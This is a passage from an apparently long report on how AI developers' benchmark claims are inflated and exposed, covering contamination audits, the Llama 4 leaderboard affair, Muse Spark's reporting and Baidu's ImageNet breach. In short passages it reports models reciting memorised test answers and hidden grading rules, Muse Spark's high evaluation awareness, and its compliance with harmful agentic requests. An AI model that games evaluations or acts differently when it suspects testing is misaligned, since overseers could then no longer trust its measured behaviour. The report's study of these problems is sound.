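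A competitor uncovered the practice. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard. In November 2024, the company asked the organisers why one of its models appeared in fewer contests than proprietary ones. In those discussions, it learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling, but the researchers kept seeing code-named models and unequal sampling, and began a systematic study.

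Competitors have the skill and motive to investigate that most customers lack, but they also have a motive to exaggerate. Singh and colleagues disclose their own involvement in the leaderboard. Although they exposed the practice, even they could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, and outsiders still cannot calculate how many points any developer gained.

### Searching for test questions in training data

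If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for benchmark questions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for large open collections of text. It found between 1.5% and 40.1% of the questions from SQuAD, a reading test, depending on the collection.

Searching training data for wording that matches test questions misses rephrased versions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for questions with the same meaning. It examined all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the much larger pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had already tried to remove test questions. The data still contained near-equivalents of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces and all of those from MBPP, both programming tests, according to the study's online summary, *Soft contamination*.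 In experiments, training on near-equivalents raised scores by up to 22 percentage points.

When a developer publishes a model but not its training data, researchers can check whether the model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a check on four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if no part of it had been in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it with the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and reproduced a typing error from one of the original problems.

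The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

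After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is too harsh, because the model could have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%, which must be far below its real ability. But the check also misses rephrased questions and ones the model learned but can't recite, so the small losses of DeepSeek and Tencent do not prove that their data were clean. The researchers ran the benchmarks themselves, so the table doesn't show how inflated any developer's published score was.

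A model's written reasoning on long tasks sometimes shows signs that the benchmark has leaked. Schaeffer and Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which grades work with hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in those tests, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model still followed the original rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of the audit and found possible hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks for the new model and one for its predecessor.

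One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none. Music textbooks also give ranges for these voices, so a single match like this is weak evidence. The difference between two successive models on the same tasks is stronger evidence.

For closed models, outsiders often have to rely on statistical signs, such as whether a model predicts the wording of test questions unusually well. These methods are often wrong. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

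Shihab and colleagues also worked out when an audit that finds nothing should reassure anyone. Let α be the share of a benchmark's questions that the model saw in training. Let e be the average difference between seen and unseen questions on whatever the auditor measures, divided by the standard deviation for unseen questions. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting contamination needs about

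m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. If e is 0.5 and the model saw a tenth of the benchmark, that is about 2,500 questions. With a 200-question benchmark, the auditor would reach an 80% chance of detection only if the model had seen at least 35% of it. The formula is only a rough guide, since it proved unreliable in their experiments when it called for few questions. They also found that rephrased questions left a weaker trace than exact copies, so the contamination that word searches miss is also harder to detect from a model's behaviour.

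### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

A large developer can investigate more thoroughly than most outsiders. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model sees the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests that grade its solution. Developers used the benchmark as a standard measure of programming ability in their launch announcements for about 18 months.

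OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized when the project introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on every task. GPT-5 had the official solutions and up to 15 turns per task to draw out details from the other model. A judging model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models reproduced official solutions or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks, and that Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

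The audit also found faults that lowered scores. Of 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where contamination was rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, this time because of broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

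The pass rate is hard to reconcile with the human reviewers' count. They thought the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests were too lenient, which helps a model. They thought another 24.7% had a different main fault, such as a test that requires something the description omits. If honest solutions always failed those tasks, no model could score above 75.3%. The best models may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them from training, or the reviewers may have counted some solvable tasks as broken.

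Neither audit calculated how many points any developer's published score had gained. The first implicated models from all three companies it tested, including OpenAI's own, so customers had little reason to trust one company less than another. It discredited a benchmark but did not show that any particular developer had overstated its results. By the time it came out, the developers had moved on to newer models.

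### One benchmark name, several scores

When a rerun produces a different score, the harness may be the reason. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models with tables of results. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables and found large differences in the scores reported for models that appeared in two of them.

On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported much higher scores for both, 50.3% and 46.7%, so it was clearly not making its competitors look bad on this benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Meta reported a lower score for Opus 5 (68.3%) than Anthropic did (75.4%). Google's table also listed 75.4%, but Google had copied that figure from Anthropic, so it was not independent confirmation.

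Marie attributes differences this large to the benchmark version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. In an earlier experiment, SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

The same problem affects comparisons between the new models. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the four launch scores ranged from 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%. Nobody had run the four models under the same conditions, so the scores don't reliably rank them. A customer who notices that two developers' tables conflict still doesn't know which developer, if either, has overstated its results.

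Independent testers' harnesses can also be flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the group made a major upgrade to its harness, computing environments and token limits in February 2026, and that the models it retested then scored significantly higher. Anyone who had compared developers' scores with the older results might have mistaken a flaw in Epoch AI's harness for inflation by the developers.

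Some harnesses allow a model to find the answers during the test. SWE-bench tasks come from real projects, so a project's later history may contain the human solution. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access. If a developer did neither, its model could look up the solution, and an outsider who ran the test properly would get a lower score without knowing why. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that the evidence would usually be in the transcripts of the model's work, which the developer holds.

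Public documents seldom contain enough detail to settle such questions. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 21 releases from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. Only 13% of these 41 documents reported the elicitation budget, or how much effort the tester put into getting a good performance from the model. None addressed all five ways the paper lists in which a model can obtain answers improperly. The two readers often disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, so the percentages are approximate. When a document omits these details, a developer accused of inflating a score can reply that the critic used a different harness, and the critic will often be unable to show otherwise.

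### The contamination of Soofi S

The clearest case of outsiders exposing an overstated score involved a developer that had made its work unusually easy to check. On 13 July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies, with funding from the federal economy ministry, released Soofi S, a German and English language model. The Soofi Team's *Soofi S Pretraining Report v1.0* claimed the highest English and German scores among fully open models and promised that outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the training data.

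When a German AI consortium launched Soofi S, it claimed, among other things, that the model led an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). People outside the consortium then found rephrased GPQA test questions, in English and German, in the published data. By 24 July, 11 days after the launch, the consortium had confirmed the problem and published a corrected report.

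The consortium traced the contamination to a mislabelled set of questions. It had deliberately trained the model on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks to teach it the format of such tests. Many benchmarks have separate practice and test sets, and the consortium's software selected the sets labelled "train". GPQA has only test questions, but the website that distributes them labels the set "train" by default, so the software selected them too. The 9.6-point lead was overstated, though very probably by accident.

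Nobody in the consortium had noticed during training that the model's score on GPQA Diamond was inflated. The score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a sudden jump, at a rate similar to the model's progress on other tests. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have had even less evidence of the inflation, and rerunning the test would have reproduced the same score.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. It said the ranking had not changed. Its audit found three more benchmarks with the same labelling problem, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. According to The Decoder, the team also made about 152,000 individual results available for checking. The company Ellamind retested the model on data it had kept private and confirmed the results, but Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so the check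 was not independent.

The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of those that are safe to train on, which should prevent the same mistake. It also searches its training data for runs of words that appear in its tests. That search could easily have missed these GPQA questions because they were rephrased.

Nicolas Flores Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, argued that the incident shows openness works, since the community could find the error only because the data were public. He is probably right about this error, which means that a developer that made the same mistake with private data could have kept its 9.6-point lead.

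### Does openness raise the risk of exposure?

When two developers make the same mistake, the one that publishes more is more likely to be exposed. Critics could search the training data of Soofi S and Olmo 3 because their makers had released it. The recitation check on ERNIE was possible because Baidu had published the base model. Cursor's codebase had also entered the training data of Grok 4.5, but outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this if Cursor had not disclosed it.

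Karpoff and colleagues' figures for false accounts give a rough idea of how the chance of exposure affects incentives. By those figures, a company that inflates its value would break even, on average, if the chance of exposure were about 25%. Suppose that an open developer has a 60% chance of exposure and a closed one has a 10% chance. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. For each dollar of inflated value, the open developer would expect to lose $1.45 and the closed one would expect to gain $0.59, so reputation would deter only the open developer.

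The open developer could reduce its expected loss by checking its data more carefully or by no longer publishing it. Careful checking takes a lot of work and can fail, as it did for Olmo 3. Keeping the data private takes little effort and also hides mistakes the developer hasn't noticed. A penalty for exposed errors may therefore lead some developers to publish less, even if they don't want to deceive anyone.

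Developers that keep their models' weights and training data private still run some risk of being found out. OpenAI got Claude and Gemini to output official task solutions by questioning them, without access to their weights or training data. But this required a rival company with a strong model of its own, and it showed only that Claude and Gemini had seen some of the tasks.

A developer's loss may also depend on how the error is revealed. A developer that has published its data can argue that it hid nothing, and a quick correction supports that argument. This could make an open developer's loss much smaller than the one in the calculation. Soofi S is no guide to how much smaller, because it is a publicly funded, non-commercial project with few sales to lose.

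Some developers report contamination before anyone else finds it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes a search of training data for questions from about 30 benchmarks. The search found matches, including paraphrases, for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and for 1,254 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Nvidia gave its critics figures they lack for most of its competitors, so a careless reader could conclude that Nvidia's models are the most contaminated.

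Openness can also help a developer whose results hold up. DeepSeek's and Tencent's scores fell by less than two points when the researchers counted answers to leaked questions as wrong, a test that was possible only because both companies had published their base models. If customers rewarded such evidence and treated secrecy as a warning, closed developers would have a reason to be more open. But Angulo and colleagues found that nearly everyone leaves out the details needed to check a score, so customers can hardly single out one developer for doing so.

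## Meta's Llama 4 and the releases that followed

Openness also made it easy to catch Meta in April 2025. Anyone could download its Llama 4 models, so testers could compare them with the version whose score Meta had advertised, and they noticed the difference within days. Nine months later, one of Meta's most senior scientists publicly described what the company had done and how its chief executive had reacted.

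### A score from a version nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena). That put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*.

The score was correct, but it came from a different version of Maverick than the downloadable one Meta was using it to advertise. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" while praising Maverick's performance for its cost. The fine print added that Meta had optimised this version for conversation. A careful reader could therefore learn that the score came from another version, but not how much worse the downloadable one would do.

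According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, several testers soon reported that Maverick performed very differently on LMArena than on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. The leaderboard's operator responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It released more than 2,000 contests so that people could read the answers voters had compared, and it promised to rank the downloadable version. It also said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its own policies to prevent a repeat.

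Meta had not clearly broken the leaderboard's old policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the policies did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had entered the model under a name ending in "Experimental". But the leaderboard's operator had its own reputation to protect, because a ranking is of little use to people who cannot get the models in it.

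By 11 April, the downloadable Maverick was 32nd on the leaderboard. It ranked below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

A fall of 30 places can exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models have nearly equal scores. In Singh and colleagues' live experiment a month earlier, each place was worth about 3.5 points. At that rate, 30 places would be worth a little over 100 points, and voters would prefer the experimental version in about 65% of direct comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because scores may have been further apart near the top of the table. Luck in picking the best of Meta's 27 private variants would account for only about 22 of those points. If these estimates are roughly right, voters did prefer the experimental version to the one Meta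 released.

Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's vice-president for generative AI, denied it and said Meta would never do that. The leaderboard result is no evidence either way, because Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise.

The first commentators were scornful but not very surprised. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, treated the score as typical of a company he had covered for years. Gizmodo's writer, who had once run a benchmarking laboratory, called the affair "hilarious", compared it with the tricks of phone and laptop makers, and predicted more such cases. Both writers seem to have had little trust in such scores before the affair.

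### LeCun's account

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team used different models for different benchmarks to improve the numbers. His account goes further than Meta's explanation in April 2025, which concerned one version on one leaderboard.

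LeCun was not a neutral witness. He was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and spoke dismissively of the new boss Meta had placed above him. He had also said he'd had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. But his account fits what outsiders had already found on the leaderboard. It is unclear which other benchmarks he meant, though Epoch AI roughly reproduced Maverick's score on the GPQA science questions when it reran the test on the released model.

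LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. He said that many people had left and that more would.

If he is right, the people who decided what to publish did suffer for it. The argument that reputation deters overstatement depends on this, and shareholders' losses cannot establish it. But an engineer who had objected to the choice of model would have been in the same sidelined organisation as the colleagues who made it. Collective punishment gives staff a reason to watch what their colleagues publish, but it does little to reward anyone who refuses to go along.

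### What Meta did next

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. It also hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rivals, offering pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In March 2026, Meta set up a separate unit for applied AI engineering, whose head reported to the chief technology officer.

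Meta did not make its next flagship model, Muse Spark, available for download, though it said it hoped to release future versions openly. At first, only selected partners could use the model from their own software.

These events followed the overstatement, but they were not necessarily all penalties for it. LeCun's departure, for example, had other causes. He disagreed with the company about language models, disliked the new reporting line and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

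### Punishment or a weak model?

Only part of what followed Llama 4 can count as a penalty for the overstatement, as with the share-price falls that Karpoff and colleagues studied. If Meta had advertised only the downloadable model's leaderboard score, Zuckerberg would still have learned that his company was behind and might have reorganised it anyway.

LeCun's interview is the best evidence that Zuckerberg was punishing the overstatement. LeCun said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved in the fudged results and sidelined the organisation as a consequence. The other evidence is mostly about timing. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Meta reorganised its AI laboratories after critics had alleged contamination. But it doesn't say that the allegations caused the reorganisation, and it refers to the contamination allegation, which Meta denied, not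 to the leaderboard version of the model, which Meta acknowledged.

Other evidence also suggests that the model itself was the main problem. According to Kahn, critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 at release. LeCun said that the product teams had chosen what was safe and proven over new ideas from researchers, and that companies fall behind when they do this.

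Meta's remedy, buying research talent and computing power on an enormous scale, also looks like a response to weakness. If Zuckerberg had been worried only about honesty, he could have replaced whoever approved the launch figures and had someone check the next set, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Google tested ten private variants on the same leaderboard in early 2025, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro was in first place when Llama 4 came out. The private tests led to no known upheaval at Google. This fits the idea that developers face less fallout when their model is strong, but the comparison is imperfect because Google's conduct was also milder. Nobody has shown that it advertised one version and released another.

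The two causes may be hard to separate even in principle. If Zuckerberg saw the score of 1417 and believed that Llama 4 was nearly the best model in the world, he was among those misled, and his loss of confidence in the team was a reputational penalty imposed by an employer on its staff. If he knew about the experimental version all along, he was more likely angry about the weak model or the embarrassment. LeCun's remarks are consistent with either possibility.

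Some facts would help to settle it:

- *When Zuckerberg lost confidence.* If internal messages dated it to before the launch, or to months after the leaderboard dispute, the weak model would be the likelier reason.
- *Who lost influence.* If the people who had chosen the advertised scores were moved while those who had trained the model kept their positions, that would suggest punishment.
- *What happened in comparable cases.* Llama 4 was both weak and overstated, so it cannot show what either fault would have cost alone. One would need to compare it with weak models whose makers reported them accurately, and with strong models whose makers did not.

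Meta's share price is little help in measuring any reputational damage from the leaderboard dispute, because US tariff announcements were moving the whole market in the week of the launch.

Customers had few ways to punish Meta, because Llama 4 was free to download and a developer who felt misled had no payments to withdraw. Meta could still lose its standing with the developers who built on Llama and with the researchers it wanted to hire. The huge pay packages it offered researchers may have included a premium for joining a company that people distrusted, but Meta's laboratory had fallen behind, so it would have had to pay a great deal even if people had trusted it.

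Meta probably spent most of the money because its model was weak. The overstatement may well be why Zuckerberg lost trust in the existing team instead of giving it more resources, but that conclusion depends heavily on one man's account.

### Muse Spark and its reception

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year to the day after the leaderboard operator's statement. This time, it gave an outside tester early access. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind models from only three other developers. Comparing that with Llama 4's scores of 18 and 13 somewhat exaggerates Meta's progress, because Muse Spark could reason step by step before answering and the Llama models could not.

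Artificial Analysis had early access to Muse Spark but still found that its results on agentic tasks did not stand out. The model scored 1427 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that uses a chess-style rating, against 1676 for GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged in its launch material that the model lagged on long agentic tasks and coding. Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026) records an evaluation completed on launch day. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Third-Party Scorecard Arrives* reports that Epoch AI later gave the model 154 on its index of general capability, above GPT-5.2.

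Meta's reported score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam still needed careful reading, because it came from "contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the ordinary "thinking" mode. Meta reasonably presented contemplating mode as a competitor to similar modes from Google and OpenAI. But someone who compared the 58% with the 44.7% that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro would wrongly conclude that Meta's model scored higher in ordinary use.

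Fortune's coverage shows that Meta's old conduct still affected how people received its new results. Kahn wrote that Muse Spark would put Meta back in the race if independent experts confirmed the scores, then reminded readers that the company had been caught manipulating Llama 4's results. Three months later, Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, mentioned the accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, along with Meta's denial, but not the unreleased version. Meta was therefore still getting bad publicity for an allegation that nobody had proved. Such publicity may deter developers in general, but it does not closely reflect what a developer actually did.

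Investors seem to have cared more about the new model than about the Llama 4 affair. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* says Meta's shares rose roughly 7% to 9% on the announcement, citing the financial site Invezz. This is weak evidence, since the figure is second-hand and includes any movement in the wider market. If even part of the rise was due to Muse Spark, the Llama 4 affair did not stop investors from rewarding good results. But the rise doesn't show that they trusted Meta's own reporting of those results, because outside scores were available the same day.

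The rise also suggests how strong the temptation to overstate can be. A 1% rise in a company's share price gains its shareholders $10 billion for every $1 trillion the company is worth.

Meta published its full safety report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on 28 April, 20 days after the launch, when people were already using the model in Meta's apps. The report includes several unflattering results. Muse Spark complied with 26% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, which tests misuse of models that have been given tools, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also disclosed that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often remarked that it was probably being tested. Kahn's article shows that Meta had already mentioned this finding at launch.

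### The evaluation reports for versions 1.1 and 1.3

Meta published a more detailed account of its methods with the next version, in July 2026. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta ran its own model's capability tests through the Meta Model API, the service that gave developers access to the model. This practice directly addresses the fault in the Llama 4 launch because it ties the scores to the model offered to developers.

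Several other choices worked against Meta's own model. On most benchmarks outside coding and agentic work, Meta used the higher of each rival's self-reported score and Meta's own measurement, which tends to favour the rival slightly. For coding and agentic tasks, it generally used the rivals' own figures. Meta also warned that its tools might not have brought out the best performance from the rivals it tested itself.

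Meta also took some precautions against leaked answers. It disabled internet access on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and blocked four websites that might contain answers to Humanity's Last Exam. It disclosed that its earlier scores on DeepSearchQA, a web-research test, had changed "slightly" after it fixed some grading and technical problems, but it did not say by how much or in which direction. At launch, Muse Spark had led Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark by only 1.1 points, so even a slight correction could have changed which model scored higher.

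Meta's choice of rivals was less impressive. It compared version 1.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weiss pointed out that Meta left out the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that version 1.1 trailed those models on one public coding leaderboard. Meta knew about at least one of them, because its report cites OpenAI's June system card for a preview of GPT-5.6. A chart caption in *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the new model's overall intelligence as roughly second-tier. Nothing in Meta's table was false, and it named every model, but a reader who did not follow releases closely could have thought Muse Spark was closer to the best models than it was.

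Some of the results are also open to criticism because they came from Scale AI. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had co-founded the company, and Meta owned nearly half of it. Scale created SWE-Bench Pro and runs the leaderboard from which Meta took Muse Spark 1.1's score. It also supplied the results for MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools. The entries for both benchmarks list Scale as the source but do not mention Meta's stake.

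There is no evidence that Scale favoured Meta. SWE-Bench Pro was widely used, and OpenAI had recommended it for a time, so Meta did not need a special reason to include it. Still, outsiders would find the result more convincing if a tester without ties to Meta had produced it. Meta used such testers elsewhere in the report, taking its GDPval-AA results from Artificial Analysis and two others from Vals AI.

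Some developers remained doubtful. Osmani, a software developer who planned to use version 1.1 for real work, called for more transparency about its benchmarks and thought that publishing the methodology would remove most of the scepticism. Meta had already published several pages of methodology. If a sympathetic user missed them or found them insufficient, a company may get less credit for careful reporting than it expects.

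Version 1.3 followed on 2 September 2026, and Meta again advertised scores from something its customers could not yet use. The headline scores came from a setting called "max", which Meta said it would release after more safety testing, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

However, the gap between the two settings was much smaller than the one between the two Mavericks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both settings and found roughly similar scores, with max two points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Meta had also labelled its published scores as max, which was the same model with more time to reason. A developer who bought the available setting because of those scores would have been only slightly disappointed, at least on the tests that Artificial Analysis ran.

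Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) examines the result that put Meta ahead on DeepSWE. Meta measured its own 75.4% and took its rivals' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the leaders had 74%. Two days after launch, Muse Spark 1.3 was not on that leaderboard. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so Meta's lead amounts to fewer than two of them, and Meta gave no margin of error. Meta had explained where the numbers came from, but Tenten, a specialist publication, first described Meta's own run as a third-party leaderboard result and later published a correction.

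The full results table is the best evidence against selective reporting. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 11 results, and on six of them either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol beats Meta's model (counting partial credit on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0). One of the six is Meta's internal test of instruction-following, on which both rivals score higher. Meta could have left that test out without anyone outside the company knowing.

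### Did Meta become more careful?

The main releases differ in what Meta scored and in who could use it:

| Release | What earned the headline score | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | An experimental chat version | Leaderboard voters, but no customers |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark, in more than one reasoning mode | Users of Meta's apps and selected partners |
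| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | The model offered through the API | Developers |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | The "max" setting | Outside testers, but no customers |
| Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | A separately named version | Subscribers to Meta's coding product |

The last row covers two models that Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces as the company's most capable yet. The stronger, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, developers could pay for the ordinary Muse Wonder by the token but needed a Muse Code subscription for the Full version. Customers could at least tell from the name which version had earned the score, unlike in 2025, when Meta used the name Maverick for two different models.

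Meta became more careful about stating which version it had tested, and it involved outsiders much more. It was less consistent about testing only what customers could buy and about comparing its models with the newest rivals. The improvements since the Llama 4 launch could have come from several things besides the damage to Meta's reputation.

One possible reason Meta's conduct changed is that different people were in charge. Wang's laboratory may have had better habits from the beginning. The scandal could still have contributed if Zuckerberg hired the new team partly because he no longer trusted the old one, but the sums he spent suggest that he mainly wanted people who could build better models.

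The models were also stronger. A company whose model ranks among the top five has less to gain from hiding an unflattering score than one whose model ranks 32nd. Meta's frankness about Muse Spark's agentic results is some evidence of deterrence, because those results were weak. But it was easier for Meta to be frank about them when the rest of the launch had gone well.

The leaderboard operator had changed its rules too, which made it harder for any developer to repeat what Meta had done. Outside testing firms such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI were by then publishing results on launch day, so their results would have contradicted an inflated score almost immediately. Meta may simply have adapted to a market where exaggeration was easier to spot.

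Closing the model, however, made Meta's results harder to check. Anyone could download and run Maverick, and the leaderboard's operator could add it without asking for access. Muse Spark launched without a public API, so software-based testing depended on access that Meta granted. Outsiders could not check whether the version they received was the one in Meta's apps, or examine the base model for memorised test questions. Meta removed some of these limits when it opened its API in July, but it kept the weights and training data private. The lack of another scandal is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it would be for an open model.

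A weak model from the same team would be a better test. Meta would have few good results to report, so if it again gave independent testers early access, ran its own benchmarks on the version it was selling, and published the results where its rivals did better, it would be much harder to attribute its carefulness to having a strong model.

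## Other exposed capability claims and what their makers lost

Llama 4 was weak as well as overstated, so Meta's troubles give only a rough idea of how much an exposed overstatement harms a developer. This section adds six other cases from between 2015 and 2026, involving developers that ranged from tiny start-ups to OpenAI. Some of their models were among the best of their time. In the earliest case, the developer dismissed the person it held responsible.

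### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which computer programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Three American universities ran it, and companies entered to show how good their image recognition was. Entrants sent their results to a server, which calculated their error rates. The rules allowed at most two submissions a week, which limited how far anyone could tune a program to the test.

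Baidu, the Chinese search company, first announced an error rate of 5.98%. In February 2015, Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.8%. On 11 May, Baidu reported 4.58%, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*. The Register (2015) described this as a record low.

The organisers noticed a problem three days later. On 19 May, they announced that a group had broken the submission limit, and on 2 June they named Baidu. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 over five days in March. The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick whichever of many similar programs happened to score best, and use the test results to decide what to try next.

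Baidu probably gained very little from luck. With 100,000 photographs and an error rate of 4.58%, a score has a standard deviation of about 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 independent attempts would beat the average by about 0.18 points. A team that kept to the limit could have made 48 submissions over the same 24 weeks, the best of which would beat the average by about 0.15 points. The extra attempts therefore added about 0.03 points, while Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22. The true gain is probably smaller still, because similar programs tend to fail on the same photographs. Using the scores to guide research may have helped Baidu more, but an outsider cannot calculate by how much. The organisers gave no corrected error rate and said only that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's.

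The organisers also asked Baidu not to submit anything for the next 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its research paper. About a week after the organisers named the company, Baidu announced that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit and that it had dismissed him. Chen noted in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* that the company had moved from "honest mistake" to "zero tolerance". Baidu also introduced staff training and a scientific advisory panel.

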